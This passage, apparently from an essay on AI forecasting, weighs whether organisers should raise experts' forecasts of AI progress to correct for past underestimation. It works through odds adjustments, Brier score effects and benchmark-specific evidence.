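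### Whether to correct for past underestimation

If experts have repeatedly underestimated AI, an organiser might want to raise their forecasts before publishing them, for example by multiplying the odds. Tripling the odds turns a 20% forecast into 43%, since odds of 0.25 become 0.75.

The correction improves the expected Brier score by 0.052 if the true chance was 43%, and worsens it by the same amount if the experts' 20% was right. An organiser who considers the two equally likely gets the best expected score with a figure halfway between them, about 31%. A full correction therefore makes sense only if the organiser is confident that the bias will continue.

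Organisers should be cautious about correcting forecasts for a suspected bias. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An organiser who acted on it would have lowered the next year's forecasts, just before AI progress exceeded nearly everyone's expectations. Applying a single correction to every forecast would also have made the 2022 climate forecasts worse, and it would move LEAP's 2027 forecast for driverless cars further from the present figures.

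A correction limited to benchmark scores has better support. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament in 2023 underestimated benchmark scores, and an organiser who raised LEAP's benchmark forecasts for that reason would have been closer to the outcomes. Experts had not fully corrected themselves even after the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's results in September 2025, as the institute's panel still underestimated programming scores that December.

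Even this narrower correction may become outdated. Superforecasters and experts raised their general estimates in 2026, so an organiser who raises them further could correct for the same error twice. Correcting the group's median also ignores differences between members, some of whom may already have expected rapid progress.

For now, organisers should publish the uncorrected forecast next to a trend line, where one exists, and ask experts to explain any large difference between the two. If they also want to publish a corrected forecast, they should choose the formula before the outcomes are known and score both versions afterwards. The 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Correcting these forecasts by tripling the odds would raise them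 to 23% and 3%, widening the gap between the groups from 8 to 20 percentage points.
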